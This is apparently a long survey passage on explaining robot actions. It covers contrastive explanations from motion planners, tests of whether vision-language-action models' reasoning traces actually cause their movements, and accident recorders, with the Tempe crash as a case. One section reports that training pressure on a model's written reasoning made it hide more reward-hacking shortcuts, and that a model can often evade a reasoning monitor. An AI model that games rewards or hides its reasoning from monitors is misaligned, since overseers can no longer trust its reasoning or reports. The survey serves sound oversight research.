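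Chen and colleagues showed 100 people three maps, each with seven types of explanation, ranging from none to one that combined every feature. Justifying a move by citing either the shortest route or flexibility raised people's ratings of their own understanding. Citing the shortest route also raised their trust that the explanation was correct, while citing flexibility barely did. Explaining only the critical states saved time but lowered understanding, and 57.7% of participants preferred a plain list of every move, against 26.3% for the shorter version. The combined explanation was quicker to take in than the plain list but didn't increase understanding, although the researchers had expected it to. They write in their abstract that contrastive explanations increase understanding, which holds for the single reasons but not for the full combination. Participants never chose a foil themselves,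 and the researchers didn't test whether participants could predict the robot's next move.

### Movement as a cost under constraints

Questions about a movement are harder to handle because the alternatives form a continuum. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, state the motion planner's problem as

minimise C[ξ], subject to Hᵢ[ξ] ≤ 0 for every i.

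ξ is a trajectory, which gives the robot's configuration at each moment. The configuration is usually the robot's joint angles, but it can include torques and contact forces. Each Hᵢ is a constraint, such as reaching the target or avoiding collisions. C is the cost, which in one of the paper's experiments is the sum of the squared changes in configuration from one moment to the next. A joint that turns 40 degrees in four equal steps has a cost of 4 × 10² = 400. The same turn in steps of 25, 5, 5 and 5 degrees has a cost of 700, so this planner tends to produce even movement.

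A planner may return path A when the operator expected path B because B is worse by the planner's criteria, because B breaks a constraint, or because the planner failed to find B. Brandão and colleagues tested each possibility on a simulated Toyota service robot.

**Dropping constraints.** When the planner finds no path, the software solves the problem again under every combination of constraints. If a combination leaves out the target, the software adds a penalty for distance from the target, so that the hand still gets as close as it can. From the collision-free results, it picks one that balances low cost, closeness to the target and the number of constraints kept. In the test, the robot failed to reach a water tap. The software reported that the robot would have succeeded without its speed limit and with the target 0.15 metres from its original position. An operator can act on that, perhaps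 by moving the robot closer. But the method counts constraints without ranking them, so it may propose dropping a speed limit that protects people. The number of combinations also doubles with each added constraint, from eight with three constraints to 1,024 with ten.

Some planners start with a rough path and improve it in small steps, so a bad first guess can leave them stuck. In one test, a planner that started from a straight-line guess could not find a way to move a robot arm from above a table to below it. The software tried random guesses until one led to a workable path, then gave the original guess as the reason for the failure. If no guess works within a set number of attempts, the software can report only that the problem is impossible or hard.

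**Finding the nearest feasible version of the operator's path.** An operator's path may break constraints without the operator noticing. In the test, a hypothetical user asked why the robot didn't approach a handle from the front, but the path they drew made it bump into an object behind it. The software looked for a workable path close to the drawing by minimising

C[ξ] + α Σₜ ‖ξ(t) − ξ_B(t)‖²

under the original constraints, where ξ_B is the operator's path and α sets how closely the new one should follow it. It then asked whether the user meant this corrected path, and answered that the robot's own path cost less.

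**Allowing more time.** Other planners build paths from random samples and keep improving them until time runs out. Given 10 seconds, one such planner produced a path round one side of a table to reach a shelf. When asked why the robot hadn't gone round the other side, the software ran the planner for longer and found that path after about 30 seconds. It explained that the planner had been given too little time.

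Operators can't easily draw the foil that all such questions require. The researchers specified their paths by setting joint positions by hand, which takes 14 angles for just two positions of a seven-joint arm. They acknowledge that this would not suit non-experts or fast-moving work. Their correction method replaces a roughly drawn path with the nearest feasible one, but that path may lose the feature the operator cared about. A partial foil, such as "pass to the left of the table", would be easier to state, and questions about task plans usually take this form.

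Having the robot propose the alternative can be easier still. In an example from *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot's route to a bookshelf is blocked. The software tests changes to nearby objects and finds that opening a cabinet would clear the way, but moving a cart would not. The robot then asks a person to open the cabinet. Marfil and colleagues likewise argue that a robot's counterfactuals should describe feasible changes.

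### What motion-planning experts wanted

Brandão and colleagues asked 29 experienced roboticists to rate the four explanations. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each, compared with a neutral 4 when the roboticists rated how well their existing planners explained failures. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new methods, because the roboticists judged them on four prepared examples but judged their everyday tools on a general impression.

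In a separate paper, *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues analysed what experts would want to know. Both papers describe 29 participants with a median of four years' experience and the same example problems, so they probably draw on one questionnaire and shouldn't count as independent support. The experts mostly blamed typical failures on the method, such as its settings or its first guess, but when asked which explanations would be useful, they talked more about the problem itself, such as an object being too far away or a space being cluttered.

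They also wanted explanations to include underlying causes. One wrote that running time "is usually a symptom, not a cause", so the answer about 30 seconds should have included what made the path hard to find, such as a narrow gap. Several wanted to know why the listed constraints conflicted. Others wanted a picture of where the problems were, and seven of the 29 asked for hints about what to change. One suggested telling the user that the object had to be 2 centimetres closer. These requests come mostly from people who debug planners, but an operator could use a picture of the collision or an instruction to move the part just as well.

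### Slow answers and poor planners

If the operator supplies a complete path that breaks no constraints, the software can compare its score with that of the robot's path. Otherwise, the planner usually has to run at least once more to produce a contrastive answer. Krarup and colleagues measured the delay on 840 task-planning problems, each with a randomly generated question. For every underlying problem, the median wait was less than 4 seconds longer than the original planning time, but the worst was 117 seconds longer. The planner ran out of time on 86 of the 840 problems. The most common question in their first study, why the plan includes a particular action, also failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable before a robot starts work, but much less so once it is moving.

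The answers also exposed weaknesses in the planner. On the harder problems, many of the random suggestions led to better plans than the original. One cut the length of a plan for moving and stacking crates from about 256 units to 171. Adding a constraint can't make new plans available, so the planner must have missed the better one. In such a case the robot has no good answer to the operator's question and should offer the better plan instead.

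The same applies to movement. The path that took 30 seconds to find was the shorter of the two, so the operator who expected it was right. Three of the experts objected to the explanation about starting guesses on similar grounds, saying the planner should have tried several. A failed search can also mislead an operator into thinking a task is impossible. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026), which sets out formal conditions for a successful manipulation, acknowledges that a different motion planner might succeed where one has failed. "My planner found no way to open the oven in 10 seconds" is therefore more accurate than "I can't open the oven", and the operator can see from it that a longer search might be worthwhile.

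### Why this much force?

Explanations of force are far less developed. Brandão and colleagues' formula allows for contact forces, but all their examples concern paths. Recent work on contact gives robots force limits that an explanation could cite, but it doesn't use them to answer operators' questions.

*Bi-manual Stabilization of the Cervical Spine for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that holds a person's head between its hands. It needs a firm grip to resist disturbances, but the pressure on each area of contact must stay below 1.3 megapascals. If an operator asked why it didn't squeeze harder, the answer would depend on the contact area. The limit corresponds to 130 newtons spread evenly over one square centimetre, or 260 newtons over two. The robot might therefore tell the operator that changing to softer pads would allow a stronger grip by spreading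 the force over a larger area.

Replanning helps less with questions about contact than with questions about routes. To say what would have happened at a different force, the software has to predict the contact from estimates such as the friction between the robot's fingers and a metal bracket. Replanning can also be slow. *Approximately Optimal Global Planning for Contact-Rich SE(2) Manipulation* (2026) tests whether a contact task can be planned in under a minute, so an operator might wait about that long for an answer to each question like "why not push from the other side?"

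In many robots, no planner chooses the force. *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026) describes a controller for a remotely operated arm and hand that compares measured forces with targets or limits and adjusts the movement accordingly. It doesn't compare alternative forces, so it has no rejected option to report. An accurate explanation would give the target or limit, the measured force and the correction.

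Explaining a choice of force is difficult when the robot follows a learned policy. *ContactRL* (2025) trains a robot arm in simulation to touch a person's hand with no more than 50 newtons of force, because contact above that limit would cause discomfort. The robot could cite this limit when asked why it didn't press harder. That would explain what the designers intended, but not necessarily why the policy produced a particular push.

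## Whether a learned robot policy acts on the reasons it states

Some vision-language-action models write a reasoning trace before they move, such as "the bracket is to the right of the hand, so move right". The operator can read this trace while there is still time to stop the robot, unlike an explanation that a language model writes after a failure. But the trace justifies the movement only if it helps determine how the robot moves. The network also receives the camera images directly, so it could choose a movement from the images and write a sensible trace that plays no part in the choice.

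### Writing a reason, then a movement

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built an early model of this kind from OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. OpenVLA produces each movement command as seven tokens, the small units in which language models read and write text. It divides the range of each number in the command into 256 steps and represents each step by a token. If a sideways speed can range from −10 to 10 centimetres a second, one step is about 0.08 centimetres a second.

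Zawalski and colleagues trained the model to write a trace first, which raised the total to about 350 tokens. The trace always has the same six parts.

| Part | What the model writes | For the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction in other words | "Put the metal bracket in the third slot" |
| Plan | All the steps | "Reach the bracket, grasp it, move to the tray, release it" |
| Subtask | The step to do now, and why | "The hand is empty, so reach the bracket" |
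| Move | A direction, and why | "The bracket is to the right, so move right" |
| Gripper | The hand's position in the image | Pixel coordinates |
| Objects | Every object's name and location | "Bracket" and "tray", with the corners of a box around each |

The model generates each token from everything before it, so the image, the instruction and the trace can all influence the movement tokens. However, the design does not guarantee that the trace will affect the movement.

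The training data gives some reason to doubt that the policy acts on the reasons it states. Recordings of people steering a robot arm don't include their reasons, so the researchers used software to make them up. At each point in a recording, a program calculated which way the arm moved over the next four time steps, and a language model, Gemini 1.0, wrote a plan and short reasons to fit. The policy therefore learned to explain its movements in advance by imitating explanations that Gemini wrote after being told the movement.

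In 314 trials per model with a real arm, the traces raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 66% with the usual camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A version that wrote only the subtasks succeeded 48% of the time with either view, so the directions, positions and outlines accounted for much of the improvement.

The traces also let people correct the robot. On the hardest tasks, the policy succeeded 32% of the time by itself. When a person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall", success rose to 80%. ChatGPT rewrote the trace to reflect the remark, and the policy kept the new version for five steps. OpenVLA and another model without traces received the same kind of help as part of the instruction, but improved less.

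A trace can also reveal a mistake. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its trace had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a model's movements could still depart from its written plan, although they found that the two often correlated strongly.

Writing 350 tokens for every movement is slow. In a test with 25 trials, reusing parts of the trace for five steps made the policy 24% faster, and its success rate was 72% instead of 63%. An operator reading the reused parts would sometimes see a description of the scene from several movements earlier.

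### Helping, matching and causing

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy selects its action. Much of the work on robots' reasoning traces concerns a third property, whether the robot does what it wrote, and each of the three needs its own test.

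| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The trace improves performance | Compare success with and without traces |
| The movement matches the trace | Compare what the robot wrote with what it did |
| The trace causes the movement | Rewrite the trace, leave the image alone, and see whether the movement changes to fit |

A robot's action can match its stated reason without depending on it. Suppose a robot writes "the bracket is oily, so grip with 12 newtons" and then grips with 12 newtons. The network may have learned to grip hard whenever it sees shiny metal, and to write "oily" about the same images. If so, the hand will still grip with 12 newtons when someone changes the text to "the bracket is dry, so grip with 8 newtons". An operator who believed the stated reason might wipe the bracket clean and expect a gentler grip, which could matter if the part is fragile.

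A policy may perform better after learning to state reasons even if those reasons have no effect on its movements. Learning to write about oil and outlines may train the network to detect useful features in the images, which would itself improve the movements.

### A definition by intervention

Foutter and colleagues work with driving models, whose traces have three stages: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision such as "yield" or "turn right" (z₃). The observation, o, consists of camera images and the car's own motion, and the action, a, is a path for the next few seconds. In a faithful policy, by their definition, each stage depends only on the one before:

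p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃).

They then define faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites a stage. For any stage k and any replacement text z_k′,

p(a | do(z_k = z_k′), o, earlier stages) = E[p(a | z₃)],

where E is the average over whatever the policy goes on to write after the replacement. The path must follow from the new text, and neither the image nor the original text may affect it by another route. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right.

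For example, suppose a researcher replaces the justification with "a fallen tree blocks this lane", and the policy then writes "change lane" in 90% of trials and "stop" in the other 10%. If the policy normally changes lane 95% of the time after writing "change lane" and never after writing "stop", it should change lane in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of these trials if it is faithful. If it does so in only 30%, something other than the trace largely determines its path.

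This definition of faithfulness is stricter than an operator needs. A robot that follows its stated decision but uses its camera for the details would not meet it, because "turn right" doesn't include the curve of the road and "grip the bracket" doesn't include the bracket's position to the millimetre. A more practical standard would be that changing a stated reason changes the movement in the way a reader would expect. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee safety, since a perfectly faithful car would follow a mistaken "turn right" even if there were a wall there.

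### Five checks on the written trace

Editing traces one at a time is too cumbersome to serve as a training goal, so Foutter and colleagues look for signs of unfaithfulness in traces as the model wrote them. They check that:

- the scene description fits the observation;
- the justification follows from the scene description;
- the decision follows from the justification;
- the path carries out the decision;
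- the path also fits the justification.

They score each check 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so one failure makes the total zero. A model that passed each of the five checks 90% of the time, with each result independent of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Foutter and colleagues prove that a policy that is faithful by their definition passes every check if the judge makes no mistakes. A failure is therefore evidence that the trace is unfaithful, but an unfaithful trace can also pass. The robot with the oily bracket could pass all five checks even though its network set the force from the shine on the metal. Its description fits the image, its reason and chosen force make sense, and it grips as stated.

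Before training on these checks, the researchers examined whether better driving comes with better traces. Using 200 samples from Alpamayo, a family of driving models, they compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with one also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. An annotator judged whether the two versions' responses differed substantially and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then measured which version's path was closer to an expert's.

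Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways accuracy most reliably where it had also improved the trace. But accuracy also rose in cases where neither version's trace fitted the scene or the earlier version's trace was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right, because dividing 200 samples among several categories leaves few in each. Nobody edited the traces either, so the study can't show whether any of them caused a path.

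### Training a policy to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues next trained a small network, Pinocchio, to estimate whether a trace passes each check, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four people also labelled 100 traces, and Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a driving policy on about 100,000 scenarios, rewarding it for staying close to the expert's path, getting high scores from Pinocchio and using the right format.

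They trained it on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany.

| What the training rewarded | Passed all five checks | Path carried out the decision | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond copying demonstrations | 27.7% | 60.1% | 6.12 |
| An accurate path | 43.4% | 73.6% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning like the expert's | 57.5% | 78.3% | 4.28 |
| An accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 82.5% | 4.32 |

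Adding Pinocchio raised the share of consistent traces by 18 percentage points over training for accuracy alone, but also increased path error by about 4%. Almost four traces in ten still failed at least one check. Rewarding reasoning like the expert's produced more accurate scene descriptions than Pinocchio did (76.9% fitted the images, against 69.2%). Gemini supplied Pinocchio's labels and also judged the final results, so part of the improvement may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments.

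In a further test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, a policy trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, then sped up. Alpamayo planned to yield but steered without braking. The policy trained with Pinocchio braked and gave a matching reason. It recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, against about 4.5% for each of the others. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is about five scenes against three.

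The added hazards are not a direct test of causality, although the paper presents them as one, because a cyclist in the image can affect the trace and the path separately. A policy would pass if the image caused it both to brake and to write "braking for a cyclist", even if the words had no effect on the braking. Testing whether the words affect the action requires changing them while keeping the scene the same.

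*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm received a corrupted instruction but was given the correct reasoning trace. The correct trace restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, leaving 38.0 points unrecovered. An operator who corrects such a robot's trace can therefore expect to influence its actions, but shouldn't assume that the correction will fully determine them.

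### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

When a robot's plan is right but its movements are wrong, one solution is to check each movement against the plan before the robot makes it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this without retraining the model. The model switches between generating text and generating movements. One special marker starts a passage of text that lists the whole plan, what the robot has done and what it needs to do next. Another marker activates a part of the network that turns random noise into a smooth movement.

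On a set of familiar kitchen and tabletop tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. The model might write that it needs to pick up the soup and then reach for the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues call this a gap in faithfulness, though they mean only that the outcome doesn't match the plan. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
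2. It generates ten possible movement sequences, which differ because each starts from different noise.
3. A simulator predicts the result of each one.
4. Another model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the first image of the task and judges whether the robot has completed the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Generating several candidates helps because the model can often produce the right movement, though not on every attempt. If each candidate has a 30% chance of fitting the plan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten fits is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. With a 5% chance each, it is only 40%. If the model never produces the right movement, checking more candidates won't help.

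The method succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. On new combinations of skills the model had already learned, it outperformed the comparison methods by up to 15%. Changing the background and camera viewpoint made every method less successful, but this one still succeeded in 45% of trials, more than 17% ahead of the next best. Wu and colleagues report a delay of 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, mostly from waiting for GPT-4o.

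The check also makes the written step affect what the robot does, which the step may not do inside the network. If an operator changes "soup" to "butter", a different candidate passes and the robot picks up something else. But the check covers only what the robot does next, not its reasons, so a robot that picked up the soup for a bad reason would pass just as easily.

Wu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where the software could predict outcomes with copies of the same simulator the robot was working in. They suggest that a real robot could use a learned model of the world or a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of its workplace. The predictions would then be only as good as the model or twin. To predict that an oily bracket would slip, it would have to include the oil, and a robot with that information could have gripped harder from the start.

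GPT-4o also receives only the first and last images, so a movement could pass even if it knocked over a box or squeezed someone's hand before reaching the right result. A robot working near people, or a surgical robot instructed in words, would therefore need separate limits on speed and force.

In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, moved the checking from the robot's working hours into its training. Their traces include the intended movement and a waypoint, the place in the camera image where the gripper should end up. During training, the model produces several candidate movements for each trace, and each candidate receives the reward

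R = −Σₖ λₖeₖ + λ exp(−d/τ).

The errors eₖ measure how far the candidate departs from the stated movement in position, rotation and gripper opening or closing. The distance d is measured from the stated waypoint to the gripper's position in a predicted image of the result. The weights λ set how much each term counts, and τ sets how quickly the waypoint score falls as d grows. If τ is 20 pixels, the waypoint score is 37% of its maximum at a distance of 20 pixels and 5% at 60 pixels.

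The training teaches the model which starting noise tends to lead to a movement that matches the written trace. In operation, the robot then needs to generate only one movement, without a simulator to check it. Zhang and colleagues report higher success rates in two simulated benchmarks and on real manipulation tasks. This stage leaves the part of the network that writes the traces unchanged, so it can improve the match only by changing the movements.

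### When training rewards good-looking reasons

Pinocchio's reward applies to the reasoning trace as well as the path. A policy can increase its reward by acting on its stated reasons, or by writing more convincing reasons for what it would have done anyway. The reward can't distinguish between the two because it depends only on whether the observation, trace and path fit together. Training of this kind could therefore make an unfaithful trace harder to recognise.

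Evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from its behavior comes from Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that some researchers use to identify why robots failed. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers a small training run, separate from any product, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's results on reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a shortcut instead of doing the task. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.

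The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts out of its reasoning at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts the model originally took. In a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the pressure caused the omissions.

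This result comes from a language model, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a robot. Pinocchio also uses a different reward, which favours consistent traces and does not penalise unflattering ones, so a policy that wrote "the part is stuck, so press beyond the usual limit" and then did so could score well. The risk would be greater if developers also penalised traces for mentioning excessive force. The quickest way for the policy to avoid the penalty might be to stop mentioning the force while still applying it.

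In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy to "avoid training directly against our monitors". According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and although the model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, it then performs worse on hard tasks. This is mildly reassuring for difficult jobs, where a model needs to reason in writing, but less so for a routine grasp, which a policy can perform without written reasoning.

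For robots, Google's policy would mean keeping some tests of faithfulness out of training. A developer who uses Pinocchio to train a robot can no longer treat favorable results from Pinocchio as independent evidence. The developer could still get independent evidence by rewriting the robot's reasoning traces and watching how it moves, as long as they don't train on the results.

### Reasoning that an operator cannot read

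Developers also have a practical reason to abandon written traces. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "put the bracket in the tray" covers many successive movements and gives little guidance on the one needed now. Language also conveys precise shapes and forces poorly.

One model reasons in lists of numbers, called continuous thoughts, and never turns them into words. During training, a second copy of the network has to predict the right movements from the same thoughts, which pushes the first copy to produce thoughts that another network can use. The researchers also removed some of the routes by which the model could choose movements without using its thoughts. On two real robots, its average success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5, an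 established model.

The thoughts in this design may well influence movement more than a written trace does, but operators can't read them, so they can't spot that the robot has mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver or fix the mistake by changing a word. Researchers could still alter the numbers and observe the effect, but they would have trouble saying which reason they had altered. If the developer added a written summary for operators, it would need its own test of faithfulness, since the robot could move well without it.

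The same concern has arisen over language models. According to TNW (2026), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere described readable reasoning in July 2025 as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Robot developers have less to lose by giving up readable reasoning, because writing it out slows their robots down.

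Operators can still read some kinds of reasoning that don't use words. Zhang and colleagues list models that reason in pictures of the intended result or in rough sketches of a path. Zawalski and colleagues trained one version of their model to predict the gripper's next four positions, which software can draw over the camera image. An operator can see from the drawing that the gripper is heading for the wrong bracket and stop it, even without knowing why it is heading there.

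## What a robot must record to explain itself afterwards

An explanation of a robot's accident is limited by what the robot recorded. If a robot drops a metal bracket and logs only "grasp failed", nobody can tell whether the bracket was oily or the gripper pressed too lightly. A language model could still write a fluent explanation from that log, but the cause it gave would be a guess. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their software, which explains a home-assistance robot's behaviour using its plans and diagnostic logs. They argue that robots should continuously log key events in sensing, movement and decision-making.

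Recording the estimated friction, the bracket's weight and the measured grip force would help narrow down why the bracket fell. In the earlier example, the robot estimated a friction coefficient of 0.4 and commanded 8 newtons per finger to hold a 4.9-newton bracket. If the force sensors measured 8 newtons and the weight was right, the true coefficient must have been below 4.9 / (2 × 8), or about 0.31, which suggests the oil was the cause. If they measured only 5 newtons, the grip could support just 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4 newtons, so even a dry bracket would have fallen. The robot sent the same command in both cases, so an operator couldn't tell them apart from a log of commands.

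### What to keep, and why

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, all timed by the same clock | What the robot could have detected, and when |
| Beliefs derived from that data | What the robot took to be true |
| Options considered | Whether it rejected a safer action or never generated one |
| The plan and its revisions | What each movement was for |
| Commands sent | What the software told the motors to do |
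| Forces and positions measured | What the motors actually did |
| Software version | Which program to test afterwards |
| Operator inputs | Whether a person approved, changed or stopped the action |
| Any justification given beforehand | What reasons the operator saw when deciding |

A robot needs to record its sensor data and its beliefs separately because they can disagree. For example, a robot might mistake a strip curtain for a wall and take a detour. If it saved only its belief, investigators would see a sensible response to a wall. If it saved only the camera images, they would see a robot avoiding an open corridor for no apparent reason. They need both records to find the mistake in perception.

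### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it would save the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the software meant to keep its actions ethical, so that investigators could find out why it made a wrong decision.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The format has fields for sensor readings, camera images, sound, typed or spoken commands and the robot's replies. It stores both the position each motor was told to reach and the position it actually reached. It records each decision as a four-digit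 code, with an optional reason.

In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and gives "obstacle detected" as its reason. Two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, while the others read 0.05. Because the robot saved these readings along with the reason, an investigator can check the reason against them.

The draft standard makes nearly all the operational fields optional, so a log could comply without containing any decisions or sensor readings. The draft also has no dedicated fields for force, the robot's plan or the options the robot rejected. Manufacturers can add their own fields, but investigators would then have to learn each manufacturer's format, which a standard should make unnecessary.

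The suggested default records motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds. A bracket dropped from half a metre hits the floor in about 0.3 seconds, so the whole accident could happen between two records. That rate may suit a slow social robot, but it's far too low for an arm handling parts.

Winfield and colleagues also want the black box to help robots answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that a robot reading its own black box would break the rule that data flows only from the robot to the black box. A separate program could answer from a copy of the data.

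### The recorder required in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer and control their own speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a driver ready to take over. It requires each car to have a recorder and allows the automated system to switch on only when the recorder is working.

The recorder makes an entry for certain events, such as the system switching on or off, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision. Some entries include a reason from a fixed list. For example, the system may have asked the driver to take over because the driver had unbuckled the seat belt. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version.

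| Information | Ethical black box (2022 draft) | Regulation 157 recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Optional | Not required |
| Beliefs about surroundings | No dedicated field | Not required |
| Plans and rejected options | No dedicated field | Not required |
| Decisions | Optional code and reason | Listed events and reasons |
| Commands and measured positions | Optional | Not required |
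| Contact force | No dedicated field | Not required |
| Software version | Optional version number for the robot | Required |
| Operator inputs | Optional text commands | Takeovers and overrides |

The Regulation 157 recorder works well for showing whether the person or the system was in control, but it can't show why the system misjudged a situation. Newer rules go further. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation 185, a broader regulation on automated driving, in June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. Guidance from April, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, adds continuous measurements around events such as collisions, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. A correction to the draft regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs'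 *ADS* (2026), proposed mandatory images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

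| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected something outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Switched between those two predictions |
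| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator took the steering wheel |

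The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

This sequence exposed a design fault. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore failed to predict that the pedestrian would keep crossing the road, although it had been tracking them for several seconds. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

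Other records, taken alone, could have misled the investigators. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward-facing videos only about two seconds before impact, but radar had first detected the pedestrian 3.6 seconds before that. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night also found visibility considerably better than the video suggested. The stored plan shows that the car was slowing for a right turn ahead when its speed fell from about 45 to 43 miles an hour, before the software recognised the emergency. From the speed record alone, the car could have seemed to be braking for the pedestrian already.

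The log shows that the car didn't brake hard, but investigators needed Uber's description of the design to understand why. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. At 43 miles an hour the car needed about 27 metres to stop at that rate, even if the brakes took full effect immediately, and it had only about 22 metres left. When braking within the limit couldn't prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

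Data about the operator mattered just as much. The operator reported using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the previous 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down for about five of the last six seconds. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that a television programme had played on the operator's account throughout the trip. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

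Because of a communication delay, the records don't show whether the planned slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. Investigators also couldn't tell whether the pedestrian had failed to notice the car or had expected it to stop. The published timeline doesn't show why the classification kept changing. The NTSB attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian partly to the system not allowing for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains the bad predictions better than it explains why a person was classified as a vehicle.

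The saved sensor data let Uber test how newer software would have responded, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber ran the data through software from September 2018 and reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included several changes, so the test can't show which of them would have prevented the crash.

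A Regulation 157 recorder would have revealed much less. It would have logged the operator's takeover and the collision, possibly with the same timestamp, but none of the changes in classification. Images covering the previous seven seconds would have helped, but they wouldn't have shown those changes either.

### Policies with no readable beliefs

The Tempe investigators could read the software's classifications because one part of the software passed them to another. A learned policy that turns camera images directly into movements may have no such classifications to save. Love and colleagues say that one advantage of building robots from separate modules is that the modules produce informative signals, such as a planned path.

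Developers can rerun a learned policy if they save the exact images, instruction, joint readings and network version. Some policies generate movements from random noise, so the log must include that noise too. If the rerun produces the same command, developers can edit an image, for example to remove oil from a bracket, and see whether the robot grips the bracket differently. This shows what the policy responds to, though it may not reveal a reason that an operator would recognise.

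A robot should save any reasoning trace its policy generates, as evidence of what the operator could read at the time. The trace is not evidence of why the robot moved as it did.

### Storage limits and gaps

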